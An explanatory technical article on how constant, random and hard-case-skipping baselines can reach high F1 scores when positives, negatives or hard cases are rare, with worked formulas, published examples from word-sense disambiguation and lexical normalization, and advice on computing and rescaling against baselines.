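# Why trivial baselines can score highly on F1 when hard cases are rare, and how to measure and report around it

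## What F1 measures and three ways in which hard cases can be rare

The F1 score combines two simpler measures, precision and recall, into a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a method picks out the members of one class, such as spam emails, patients with a disease or documents that answer a query. Textbooks and papers often recommend it over accuracy, the share of correct answers, when one class is much larger than the other. Google's introductory course on machine learning calls F1 "preferable to accuracy for class-imbalanced datasets". *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026), an astronomy paper on telling real changes in the sky from bogus ones, uses F1 for the same reason.

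Trivial baselines are methods too simple to count as solving the task, but they can still score highly on F1. A constant baseline, which gives the same answer to every item, has an F1 above 0.99 on some unbalanced test sets. A skipping baseline, which handles the easy cases correctly and ignores the hard ones, can come close to that. Whether these baselines score highly depends on which items are rare.

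### The confusion matrix

A spam filter labels each incoming message as spam or not spam. Spam is the class of interest, so spam messages are positives and ordinary messages are negatives. A spam message that the filter flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it lets through is a false negative (FN). An ordinary message that the filter flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it lets through is a true negative (TN). The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. The numbers below come from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), which doesn't tie them to a particular task.

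| | Flagged as spam | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (100 messages) | TP = 80 | FN = 20 |
| Not spam (900 messages) | FP = 90 | TN = 810 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, π | Share of items that are positive | (TP + FN) / all items | 0.100 |
| Accuracy | Share of items with the correct label | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.890 |
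| Precision | Share of positive labels that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.471 |
| Recall | Share of positive items that the method finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 |
| Specificity | Share of negative items with the correct label | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.900 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.850 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.593 |

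The last formula follows from the definition of a harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Here 1/precision is (TP + FP) / TP and 1/recall is (TP + FN) / TP. Their sum is (2TP + FP + FN) / TP, and dividing 2 by that sum gives

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the spam filter this is 160 / 270, or 0.593. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the harmonic mean is undefined when TP is 0, while the version in counts is still defined. It equals 0 as long as the method has made at least one error. If TP, FP and FN are all 0, the version in counts is undefined too. In that case, the *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a popular software library, returns 0 with a warning by default, according to its documentation.

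True negatives do not appear in the F1 formula. If another million ordinary messages arrive and the filter correctly lets them all through, accuracy rises from 0.890 to 0.9999, but F1 stays at 0.593. Each ordinary message that the filter wrongly flags still lowers F1 by adding one to FP. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) gives an example with 300 positive and 700 negative items. One classifier correctly labels 250 positives and 600 negatives, and another correctly labels 195 positives and 688 negatives. Both have an F1 of 0.769, because the second classifier does better on negatives but finds fewer positives.

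F1 therefore also depends on which class is treated as positive. If ordinary messages were the positive class, the same filter decisions would have an F1 of 0.936 instead of 0.593. Balanced accuracy would stay at 0.850, because recall and specificity would only swap values. Lipton and colleagues call this asymmetry a problem wherever both kinds of error are serious, and give the example of classifying tumours as benign or malignant. By default, scikit-learn uses the class labelled 1 as the positive class, so an arbitrary choice of labels can determine which of two very different F1 scores a paper reports.

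F1 also depends on prevalence, the share of positives in the test set. Baygin and colleagues hold recall and specificity fixed and vary only prevalence. Precision falls from 0.889 when half the items are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is. With the spam filter's recall and specificity, the corresponding F1 scores are 0.842 and 0.016, although the filter's ability to recognise each kind of message has not changed. F1 scores from test sets with different prevalence are therefore not directly comparable.

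### Averages over several classes

With more than two classes, or when both of two classes matter, there are several ways to compute a single F1. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of each class. Weighted F1 is the same average with each class weighted by its number of items. Micro F1 adds up the TP, FP and FN of all the classes, then applies the formula once.

For the spam filter, macro F1 is 0.765, weighted F1 is 0.902 and micro F1 is 0.890, while F1 for the spam class alone is 0.593. Micro F1 equals accuracy here, and Baygin and colleagues note that this always holds when each item has exactly one label. A paper that reports micro F1 over all classes in such a task is therefore reporting accuracy. Some papers use the term differently. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models that grade the output of other models, uses "micro average F1" for the F1 of the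 positive class. From here on, F1 without a qualifier means the F1 of the positive class.

### Why F1 replaced accuracy

F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of systems that search collections of documents. Normally, over 99.9% of the documents in a collection are irrelevant to a given query (Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, 2009, *Evaluation in information retrieval*), so a search engine that returned nothing would be more than 99.9% accurate. Precision and recall avoid this problem because both measure how well the system finds relevant documents. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that are returned.

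Two numbers are awkward for ranking systems, however. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in the chapter *Evaluation* of *Information Retrieval*, proposed a single measure of effectiveness, E, built from precision P and recall R:

E = 1 − 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R), where α = 1 / (β² + 1)

The parameter β is set for a user who attaches β times as much importance to recall as to precision. Lower values of E are better, so the F-measure, which is 1 − E, is a score where higher is better. F1 is the F-measure with β = 1.

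Using the harmonic mean changes how trivial methods score. A system that returns every document has a recall of 100%, so the ordinary average of its precision and recall is at least 50%. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, the system's harmonic mean is only 0.02%, as Manning and colleagues calculate. Van Rijsbergen's argument for the measure was instead that users are willing to give up less and less precision for each further unit of recall. The geometric mean also satisfies this condition, as Christen and colleagues observe, and Van Rijsbergen conceded that his theory led to no unique measure.

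The score moved beyond document search in 1992, at a competition for programs that read news reports and filled in forms about terrorist incidents. In *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, Chinchor (1992) wanted one number that favoured balanced systems. A program with 50% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.50, while one with 80% precision and 20% recall has only 0.32, although both pairs add up to 100%. The name seems to have been a mistake. Christen and colleagues pass on a recollection that the organisers took it from a different function called F in Van Rijsbergen's book.

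Sebastiani, a computer scientist who works on text classification, describes how F1 then replaced accuracy, over about twenty years, as the standard measure for two-class problems in machine learning, data mining and language processing. Christen and colleagues found many publications that gave no reason for using F1, or said only that it was common in their field. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls the practice "common but poorly motivated", partly because precision, recall and F1 don't account for how well a method handles negative items or what it would score by chance.

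Leaving out true negatives makes sense in document search, where nobody knows how many irrelevant documents there are and a search engine should not score higher because someone added a million more of them to the collection. The designer of a classifier's test set, however, chose the number of negatives, and mistakes on them may be the harmful ones, as when a test sends a healthy patient for treatment or a safety filter blocks a harmless request. Christen and colleagues conclude that F1 suits only problems in which the negative class is of no interest. This is stricter than necessary, since F1 does count false positives, but a benchmark designer still has to check whether the negative class matters.

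### Three test sets of 10,000 items

A hard case is an item that a specified simple method gets wrong, or one that belongs to a type named in advance as difficult. It can belong to any class. Each of the following test sets has 10,000 items, of which 100 are hard, and a trivial method gets exactly those 100 wrong.

| Test set | Positive items | Negative items | Hard cases | Trivial method | Accuracy | F1 |
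|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 9,900 | All 100 positives | Always answers "negative" | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | 9,900 | 100 | All 100 negatives | Always answers "positive" | 0.99 | about 0.995 |
| C | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 of the positives | Correct on all items except the hard ones | 0.99 | about 0.990 |

**Set A** is an ordinary mailbox in which 100 of 10,000 messages are spam. A filter that never flags anything has TP = 0, FP = 0, FN = 100 and TN = 9,900. Its accuracy is 9,900 / 10,000, or 0.99, but its F1 is 0 / (0 + 0 + 100), or 0. Baygin and colleagues use the same prevalence of 0.01 to show the weakness of accuracy. Their always-negative rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the value for a method that cannot tell the classes apart. The search engine that returns nothing also has an F1 of 0, as the measure's early users intended.

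The idle filter's F1 is zero only for the positive class. Averaged over both classes, its F1 is 0.497 (macro), 0.985 (weighted) or 0.990 (micro). The micro average equals accuracy here, so an author who switches to F1 because accuracy misleads, and then reports the micro average, is still reporting the same misleading number.

**Set B** could be a test collection for a spam filter, with 9,900 spam messages and 100 ordinary ones included to check whether the filter leaves ordinary mail unflagged. A filter that flags everything gets all 100 wrong and still has an F1 of about 0.995, because 100 false positives barely lower F1 when there are 9,900 true positives. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) shows, across a range of recall and specificity values, that a method easily gets a high F1 by labeling positives correctly once they are the majority.

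Positives are the majority in some real data sets. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) trains classifiers to recognise sentences too complex for Vikidia, an online encyclopedia for children. Complex sentences are the positive class and the majority, so a classifier that calls every sentence complex would have an F1 of about 0.93. The paper reports this figure and uses a different main metric. Without this baseline for comparison, a reader could easily mistake an F1 of 0.93 for a strong result. *Balanced Accuracy* warns that a language model used as a judge can likewise have a high F1 when it is excellent on positives but poor on negatives.

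**Set C** has balanced classes, with 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 ordinary ones, but 100 of the spam messages are disguised as ordinary correspondence. The hard share, written h, is the fraction of positive items that are hard cases, here 0.02. A keyword rule that catches the 4,900 obvious spam messages, misses all the disguised ones and never flags ordinary mail has an F1 of about 0.990. Checking for class imbalance would not reveal the problem, because the rare group lies inside a class. The confusion matrix would not reveal it either, because it counts missed disguised messages and missed obvious ones together as false negatives.

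Swapping the labels shows how sets B and C differ. If the 100 ordinary messages in set B become the positive class, the set becomes a copy of set A, and the F1 of the filter that flags everything drops from 0.995 to 0. The same swap in set C leaves the keyword rule's F1 at about 0.990, because the disguised messages are a small part of a large class under either labelling. The rule's balanced accuracy on set C is also 0.99, so that metric does no better. F1 keeps trivial baselines from scoring highly when the positive class is rare, but not when the negative class is rare or when the hard cases are a rare subgroup within a class of any size.

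## Calculate what a method with no skill would score

A method with no skill gives answers that do not depend on an item's content. Its expected F1 depends only on the prevalence π and the share of items it flags as positive, so anyone who knows how many positives a test set contains can calculate it without running a model.

### Always answering "positive"

Suppose a method flags every item in a test set of N items. Every positive item becomes a true positive, every negative item becomes a false positive, and there are no false negatives:

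TP = πN, FP = (1 − π)N, FN = 0

Putting these counts into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2πN / (2πN + (1 − π)N) = 2π / (1 + π)

The size of the test set cancels out, so only prevalence matters.

| Prevalence, π | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of "always positive" | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.667 | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.995 |

When negatives are rare, a method that labels every example positive has an F1 of about 1 minus half the share of negatives. Its F1 is 0.995 with 1% negatives and 0.985 with 3%.

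Solving the formula for π gives the prevalence at which the constant baseline reaches a given F1:

π = F1 / (2 − F1)

For an F1 of 0.98, the required prevalence is 0.98 / 1.02, or about 0.961. "Always positive" therefore scores above 0.98 on a test set of 10,000 items if at least 9,608 are positive. It reaches 0.90 at a prevalence of 0.818 and 0.80 at a prevalence of 0.667, so even a moderate surplus of positives can give a method with no skill a respectable F1.

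On a balanced test set, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.67, so a method that scores 0.6 does worse than that. This is easy to get wrong because many readers expect chance performance to be 0.5. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested language models on finding errors in medical text. In 178 of 240 runs, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy was at most 0.6, close to the chance level of 0.5. The paper notes that under standard practice such F1 scores would suggest moderate performance.

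### Guessing at random

A method could also flag items at random, each with probability q. On average it flags a share q of the positives and the same share q of the negatives:

TP = qπN, FP = q(1 − π)N, FN = (1 − q)πN

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, simplifies to (π + q)N, which gives

F1 ≈ 2πq / (π + q)

The result is approximate because the number of flagged items varies between runs, but the difference is negligible on a large test set. The result is the harmonic mean of π and q, since random flagging has a precision of π and a recall of q.

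| Share flagged, q | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 when π = 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
| F1 when π = 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.667 |
| F1 when π = 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.664 | 0.943 | 0.995 |

F1 rises along every row because flagging more items at random raises recall without changing precision. The derivative of F1 with respect to q is 2π² / (π + q)², which is always positive. A guesser therefore maximizes F1 by flagging everything, even when only one item in a hundred is positive. To maximize accuracy, a guesser should instead always name the larger class.

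For this reason Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, treat the always-positive classifier as the baseline to beat. They also point out that any method whose precision or recall is below π has a lower F1 than this baseline. A method can still have a lower F1 than the baseline when both are above π.

*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) gives an example from a study of whether language models can predict when a human facilitator will step into an online discussion. On one data set, OLMo 7B flagged nearly every comment. Its recall was 0.988, its precision was 0.251 and its F1 was 0.401, almost exactly what the formula gives for a prevalence of a quarter. Its F1 on the negative class was 0.000. The much larger LLaMa 70B had an F1 of only 0.107, so a ranking by F1 would put OLMo 7B far ahead. LLaMa 70B also did poorly, since its precision of 0.152 was below the prevalence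 and flagging comments at random would have given higher precision.

### The best threshold is half the best F1

Most classifiers give each item a score, and a threshold turns the scores into labels. Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on some labelled data. Lipton and colleagues worked out how this affects classifiers of different quality.

Their simplest result is for classifiers whose scores are calibrated probabilities, meaning that among items with a score of 0.3, about 30% are positive. For such a classifier, the threshold that maximises F1 equals half of the maximum F1. The reason is easiest to see from another way of writing the formula:

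F1 = 2TP / (number of positives + number flagged)

Suppose a classifier flags one more item, whose probability of being positive is s. This adds 2s to the numerator on average and always adds 1 to the denominator. A fraction goes up when the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction, so flagging the item raises F1 if 2s is greater than the current F1, or s is greater than half the current F1. The classifier should start with the most probable items and stop when the next item's probability falls below half the current F1.

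An excellent classifier with a best F1 of 0.9 should therefore use a threshold of 0.45, while a weak one with a best F1 of 0.2 should flag everything above 0.10. The threshold can't exceed 0.5 because F1 can't exceed 1. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that Zhao and others had derived a similar result shortly before.

The extreme case is an uninformative classifier, which gives every item the same score. If that score is calibrated, it equals the prevalence, π. Flagging everything has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π). The threshold is half of this, π / (1 + π), which is always smaller than π, so every item is above it. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that, for an uninformative classifier, the threshold that maximises expected F1 labels all items positive, whatever the prevalence, as long as the test set contains any positives.

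Oddly, the rule also makes the best label for an item depend on the other items in the test set, not just on how likely that item is to be positive. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If it is the most probable item in its batch, the classifier should label it positive. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the classifier should label the same item negative.

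### How tuning for F1 can turn a weak model into a constant one

Lipton and colleagues came across this problem when they built a system to tag biomedical articles with subject headings from a list of 26,853. An article can have many headings, so the system made a separate yes-or-no decision for each heading. It used only the words of the title and abstract, and compressed a vocabulary of 188,923 words into a smaller set of features to speed up training. This compression can remove the signal from very rare words, which may be the only useful clues to a rare subject.

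They then set thresholds to maximise macro F1 over all the headings. The system assigned several very rare headings, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents.

| Heading | Times assigned | Best F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Adult | 1,063 | 0.700 | 0.350 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.00047 | 0.00023 |
| Phosphinic Acids | 1,401 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |

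Each threshold is half of the best F1, as the theory predicts. The system had almost no information about "Platypus", so the best F1 and the threshold were both tiny, and hundreds of irrelevant articles passed. Someone evaluating that label alone would have noticed the F1 of 0.00047 and discarded the classifier, but the average over 26,853 headings hid the absurd labels. Thresholds that maximised micro F1 did not cause this problem, because thousands of false positives for a rare heading would have lowered the pooled score. Maximising micro F1 favours never assigning a rare heading that has no useful signal.

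The floor for macro F1 over several independent labels is the average of the floors for each label. Lipton and colleagues take two labels with prevalences of 0.5 and 0.1. Flagging everything gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, and a macro F1 of 0.42. Perfect predictions on only the rare label would raise macro F1 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 for the common label. Rare labels count for more because they have more room for improvement, although macro F1 is often said to weight all labels equally. A test with several question types likewise has a separate floor for each type.

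*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) shows a milder version of the problem. The paper counts how often 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos appealed to each of 19 values, such as security or achievement. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier found 39% fewer mentions than expert annotators had marked. At a threshold tuned for macro F1, it found 28% more. When Yeste and Rosso instead set the thresholds so that the classifier assigned each value as often as the annotators did on separate validation data, the total came within 1% of the experts' total. Macro F1 stayed the same, so over-flagging did not improve the score, at least on this data. Comparing the share of items flagged with the prevalence is a simple check that would have revealed both this bias and the problem in the platypus example.

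Threshold tuning can still be a good idea in general. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, compared tuned thresholds with the default of 0.5 on 45 tasks and four types of model, choosing each threshold on data separate from the test data. Tuning raised F1 in 138 of the 180 combinations of task and model and lowered it in 31, with an average gain of 0.059. Thirty of the tasks were synthetic, so the size of the gain may differ on real data. The models had also learned something, whereas Lipton and colleagues' warning is about labels for which a model has learned almost nothing.

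Musayev found the largest gains, 0.120 on average, when there were between 15 and 40 negatives for each positive. Beyond 100 negatives per positive, the gain fell to 0.045, plausibly because the tuning data then contained too few positives to locate the best threshold. Lipton and colleagues had described an extreme form of this problem, in which positives are very rare and a useless classifier that flags only its top-scoring item is occasionally right by luck. That single hit can beat the F1 of flagging everything. The risk doesn't start to shrink until the tuning set has more than about (1 − π) / π² items, which is roughly a million when one item in a thousand is positive. In their simulations with a million items, the thresholds chosen for a useless classifier went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing as prevalence fell. Tuning on limited data can therefore produce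 either constant baseline, although only "always positive" maximises the expected score.

### The Dutch Draw

*The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general procedure than the F1 calculations above. It is meant to give a baseline that is quick to compute, needs no training and works for any two-class problem. The paper defines a family of random classifiers, each of which labels a randomly chosen, fixed share of the test items positive and the rest negative. The classifiers differ only in this share, which runs from 0 to 1 and corresponds to q above.

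Unlike a coin-flipping guesser, a Dutch Draw classifier always flags the same number of items, so the denominator of F1 is constant and only TP is random. The expected F1 is therefore exactly 2πq / (π + q). Van de Bijl and colleagues derive such a formula for most common measures. The Dutch Draw baseline is the best expected score over all values of q.

| Measure | Expected score when flagging a share q | Best expected score | How to get it |
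|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | π | π | Any q above 0 |
| Recall | q | 1 | Flag everything |
| Specificity | 1 − q | 1 | Flag nothing |
| Accuracy | qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π) | The larger of π and 1 − π | Name the larger class |
| F1 | 2πq / (π + q) | 2π / (1 + π) | Flag everything |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any q |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0 | Any q strictly between 0 and 1 |

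The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in the last row is the correlation between predicted and true labels, computed from all four cells of the confusion matrix. The baseline for MCC does not change between test sets, nor does the one for balanced accuracy, but the baseline for F1 has to be recalculated whenever prevalence changes.

Van de Bijl and colleagues calculated the baselines for eight public data sets. The F1 baselines range from 0.209 on Bank Marketing, where 11.7% of items are positive, to 0.629 on Cleveland Heart Disease, where 45.9% are. (The paper's text gives 0.629 for Bank Marketing, but its table and the formula both give 0.209.) They also trained five standard algorithms with default settings on the heart disease data. Two of them, a decision tree and a method that copies the labels of the most similar patients, scored below the F1 baseline. The test set had only about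 30 patients, so chance may explain part of this, but a developer who saw only the F1 scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* that no classifier that ignores the input can beat the best member of this family. Their theorem covers every measure that doesn't depend on the order of the items, which includes all the measures in the table. It applies to the expected score over random orderings of the test set, because for any single ordering, some fixed list of answers matches the true labels perfectly.

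The proof works because, when the items are in random order and the guesser can't see them, the average score depends only on how many items the guesser flags. Every blind strategy is therefore a mixture of Dutch Draw classifiers, and a mixture can't have a higher average score than its best component.

This gives benchmark designers the F1 floor set by methods that ignore the input, which is 2π / (1 + π). The result covers only two-class problems, and Pries and colleagues leave the extension to more classes open. It also doesn't cover simple methods that use the input, such as a keyword rule, which can score much higher.

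### Guessing at the class rate sets a lower bar

Some papers use a different definition of chance. They imagine a guesser who flags items at the same rate as positives occur in the data, so that q = π. The formula then gives

F1 = 2π² / 2π = π

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) derives this result for any number of classes and uses it to rescale F1 so that 0 means chance performance and 1 means a perfect score.

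A method with no skill gets a higher F1 by flagging everything than by guessing at the class rate. When a fifth of the items are positive, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.333, while guessing at the class rate gives 0.2. A classifier with an F1 of 0.25 would therefore beat the class-rate baseline but score below the always-positive one. For rare positives, the always-positive F1 is almost twice the class-rate F1. The absolute gap is largest at a prevalence of about 0.41, where the two baselines are 0.586 and 0.414. It shrinks again when positives are very common. On set B, which has 9,900 spam messages and 100 ordinary ones, the always-positive F1 is 0.995 and the class-rate F1 is 0.990.

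The same gap affects rescaled scores. Flach and Kull rescale F1 so that π becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. "Always positive" then scores 0.5 at every prevalence, so a reader who takes 0 to mean no skill would think the method has considerable skill.

Sharma and colleagues apply their baseline to weighted F1, where the comparison is less one-sided. In a two-class problem, always predicting the larger class gives a higher weighted F1 than guessing randomly at the class rate only if that class makes up more than about 71% of the items. A baseline therefore has to be calculated for the exact version of F1 that a paper reports.

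### Swapping the positive class

The floor depends on which class is called positive, because prevalence does too. Set B has a floor of 0.995 when spam is the positive class. If ordinary mail is the positive class instead, π drops from 0.99 to 0.01, and the floor drops to the score of a filter that calls everything ordinary, which is 2 × 0.01 / 1.01, or about 0.02.

This changes how well a good filter appears to perform. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 95% of the spam and 95% of the ordinary mail in set B.

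| Positive class | TP | FP | FN | F1 of the filter | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 9,405 | 5 | 495 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Ordinary mail | 95 | 495 | 5 | 0.275 | 0.020 |

The filter makes the same decisions in both rows. With spam as the positive class, its F1 is high but below the floor. Switching the positive class to ordinary mail gives a low F1 that is almost 14 times the floor for that class. The low F1 also reflects a real weakness, because most of the messages the filter passes as ordinary are spam.

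With spam as the positive class, even a filter that never flags an ordinary message has to miss fewer than 99 of the 9,900 spam messages to beat the constant baseline, which leaves very little room for F1 to reflect skill. The choice of positive class is therefore worth checking whenever the class of interest is also the common one. AI safety tests such as R-Judge, on which answering "unsafe" every time scores well, raise the same issue. On a balanced test set, the constant baseline scores 0.667 whichever class is positive, but a filter that is better on one class than the other still gets a different F1 when the positive class changes.

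## Calculate what a method that skips the hard cases would score

A constant baseline can be far too easy to beat. On set C, the balanced set with 100 disguised spam messages, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, while the keyword rule reaches 0.990. A developer who compared a new filter only with the constant baseline would think an F1 of 0.98 was excellent, even though the keyword rule scores higher.

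The keyword rule is a baseline that skips the hard cases. Its F1 depends on how many hard cases the test set has and on what the rule does with them.

### Missed items, wrong answers and false alarms

Suppose a test set has P positive items, of which a share h is hard. A skipping baseline finds all the easy positives and none of the hard ones. It may also raise some false alarms, and g is their number divided by P. The counts are

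TP = (1 − h)P, FN = hP, FP = gP

and the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2(1 − h) / (2 − h + g)

P cancels out, and the easy negatives never enter the formula.

If the baseline misses every hard positive and raises no false alarms, g is 0 and F1 = 2(1 − h) / (2 − h). The keyword rule does this on set C, where h = 0.02.

In some tasks, such as giving the meaning of each word in a sentence, a method has to answer every item. If it gives the wrong meaning for a word, evaluators usually count a false positive for the meaning it gave and a false negative for the one it missed. Each hard case then adds one to both counts, so g equals h and the formula simplifies to F1 = 1 − h.

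The hard cases can also be negatives, such as newsletters that look like spam. If the baseline finds every positive but flags these too, h is 0 and F1 = 2 / (2 + g). An "always positive" baseline is the extreme case because it flags every negative.

| Value of h (or of g in the last row) | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the hard positives | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.947 |
| Gives a wrong answer to each | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
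| Flags the hard negatives | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.976 | 0.952 |

A wrong answer lowers F1 about twice as much as a miss because it adds two errors to the denominator instead of one. A method that can't solve a hard case therefore gets a higher F1 by leaving it blank, if the rules allow that.

The same formulas can be solved for the number of hard cases that a test set needs. A baseline that skips the hard cases scores above 0.98 if it misses fewer than 3.9% of the positives, gives wrong answers to fewer than 2%, or raises false alarms numbering less than 4.1% of the positives. To lower its score to 0.80, a designer would have to make a third of the positives hard if the baseline misses them, or a fifth if it answers them wrongly.

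These are the highest scores that a method that skips the hard cases can reach, since a real keyword rule also gets some easy messages wrong. If the simple method exists, running it gives a more accurate score than the formula.

### Leaving every word unchanged

Lexical normalization is the task of rewriting informal words in standard form, such as "doesnt" as "doesn't", so that software trained on edited text can process them. Most words in most posts are already standard. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen et al., 2026) assembles 17 data sets, mostly from social media, and reports the share of words that need changing in each. That share is 4.7% in Thai, 6.9% in English and 47.5% in Indonesian. A program that changes nothing, a baseline known as "leave-as-is", is therefore right on 95.3% of the Thai words, 93.1% of the English words and 52.5% of the Indonesian words. If every word counts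 as an item to answer, the baseline's micro F1 equals its accuracy, as in the second row of the table above.

Researchers who report F1 for this task usually count only the words that need changing as positives. Leave-as-is then has no true positives and an F1 of 0, like the idle spam filter on set A. Buaphet and colleagues point out that when a system changes a word that needed changing, but to the wrong thing, the error could count as a false positive or a false negative. They count it as a false positive.

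Suppose 100 words need changing, and a system corrects 60, leaves 20 alone and changes 20 to the wrong word. Under the convention of Buaphet and colleagues, precision and recall are both 0.75. Under the other convention, they are 1.00 and 0.60. F1 is 0.75 either way, because the formula weights false positives and false negatives equally. Counting each wrong change as both lowers F1 to 0.67.

### Always choosing the most frequent sense

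Word-sense disambiguation is the task of picking which meaning a word has in a particular sentence, such as whether "bank" means the side of a river or a place that keeps money. The simplest method ignores the sentence and always picks the word's most common meaning. This has been a standard baseline for decades. *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources to Disambiguate Word Sense*, a paper from 1996, credits Gale and colleagues with recommending it in 1992. The hard cases are words used with one of their less common meanings.

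Overall scores barely reflect performance on these cases. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation with Gloss-Informed Biencoders*, split a standard English test set by whether each word was used in its most frequent sense. The first-sense rule in their table picks the first sense listed in WordNet, a dictionary-like database that lists common senses first. BERT-base is a language model from 2018, and BEM is their own system, which compares the word in its sentence with the dictionary definition of each sense.

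| Method | F1 on the most frequent sense (%) | F1 on less frequent senses (%) | F1 overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first sense | 100.0 | 0.0 | 65.2 |
| BERT-base | 94.9 | 37.0 | 73.7 |
| BEM | 94.1 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| BEM with rebalanced training | 89.5 | 57.0 | 77.6 |

The first row fits the formula F1 = 1 − h, where h is the share of hard items, here 34.8%. BERT-base scored 73.7% overall even though it got almost two thirds of the hard cases wrong.

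The best recent language models do much better. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman et al., 2026) tested 57 models on 4,861 items after three professional lexicographers had reviewed the most doubtful labels. Always picking the first sense scored 61.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, and the best models from Anthropic and Google were less than a point behind. Even if all of GPT-5.5's errors were on items with a less common sense, it would still have got about 88% of those items right.

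But the prompt listed the senses in order of frequency, so a model could have raised its score by favouring the top of the list. Philippov and colleagues checked this by shuffling the senses and rerunning five models. The score for always picking the first option fell from 61.6% to 25.2%, while the models lost 0.23 points on average. The models chose the first option in about 23% of cases, down from 58%, because they still chose by meaning after the senses had moved.

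Other models do behave like the baseline. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested several on "may", which can express possibility or permission, and "must", which can express an obligation or a conclusion. Pythia, an older open model, scored 99% on possibility and 98% on obligation, the frequent senses, but 27% on permission and 19% on conclusion.

*The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), which covers slang and standard meanings of words over time, reports that GPT-4o had a micro F1 of 0.89 and a macro F1 of 0.31 on the word "cucumber" in one period. A rule that always chose the main sense would get the same scores on a word with three senses if 89% of its uses had the main one. GPT-4o named all three senses, so it was not following that rule, but it scored no better than the rule would.

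In word sense induction, a related task, a program has no list of senses to choose from, so it sorts the uses of a word into groups, ideally one per meaning. The trivial method puts all uses of a word into a single group, which is right only for words with one meaning. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, point out that older test sets contain unnaturally many ambiguous words. They built a new test set in which words and senses are as frequent as in ordinary text, and scored methods on it with a version of the F-measure for groups.

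On the older SemEval 2013 test set, a system called PolyLM scored 66.7 and the single-group method 61.2. On new data with natural sense frequencies, the single-group method scored 73.6, against 73.0 for PolyLM and 66.9 for GPT-4o. On the held-out part of that data, no method that learned from unlabelled text alone beat it, and only a method that used the dictionary Wiktionary did, with 76.0 against 74.4. The single-group method ranked higher on the new data because the hard cases were rarer. *FEWS* (2021) presents a test set with a much more even spread of senses, and for the same reason expects the most-frequent-sense rule to be weaker there than on natural text.

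### Rescale the score against the baseline

A simple correction is to measure how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score a system covers:

rescaled score = (system − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline gets 0, a perfect system gets 1, and a system that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. Sharma and colleagues rescale F1 in the same way, but their baseline is a guesser with no skill. Here the baseline is the skipping method, which is usually much harder to beat.

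In lexical normalization this is the main measure, under the name error reduction rate. Samuel and Straka (2021), in *ÚFAL at MultiLexNorm 2021*, who won a competition on the task, define it with accuracy as the score and leave-as-is as the baseline. If leaving every word alone is right 93% of the time and a system is right 95% of the time, the rate is

(0.95 − 0.93) / (1 − 0.93) = 0.02 / 0.07 ≈ 0.29

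The system has removed 29% of the errors that doing nothing would leave. Reporting the same result as "95% accurate" makes it less obvious that most of those errors remain.

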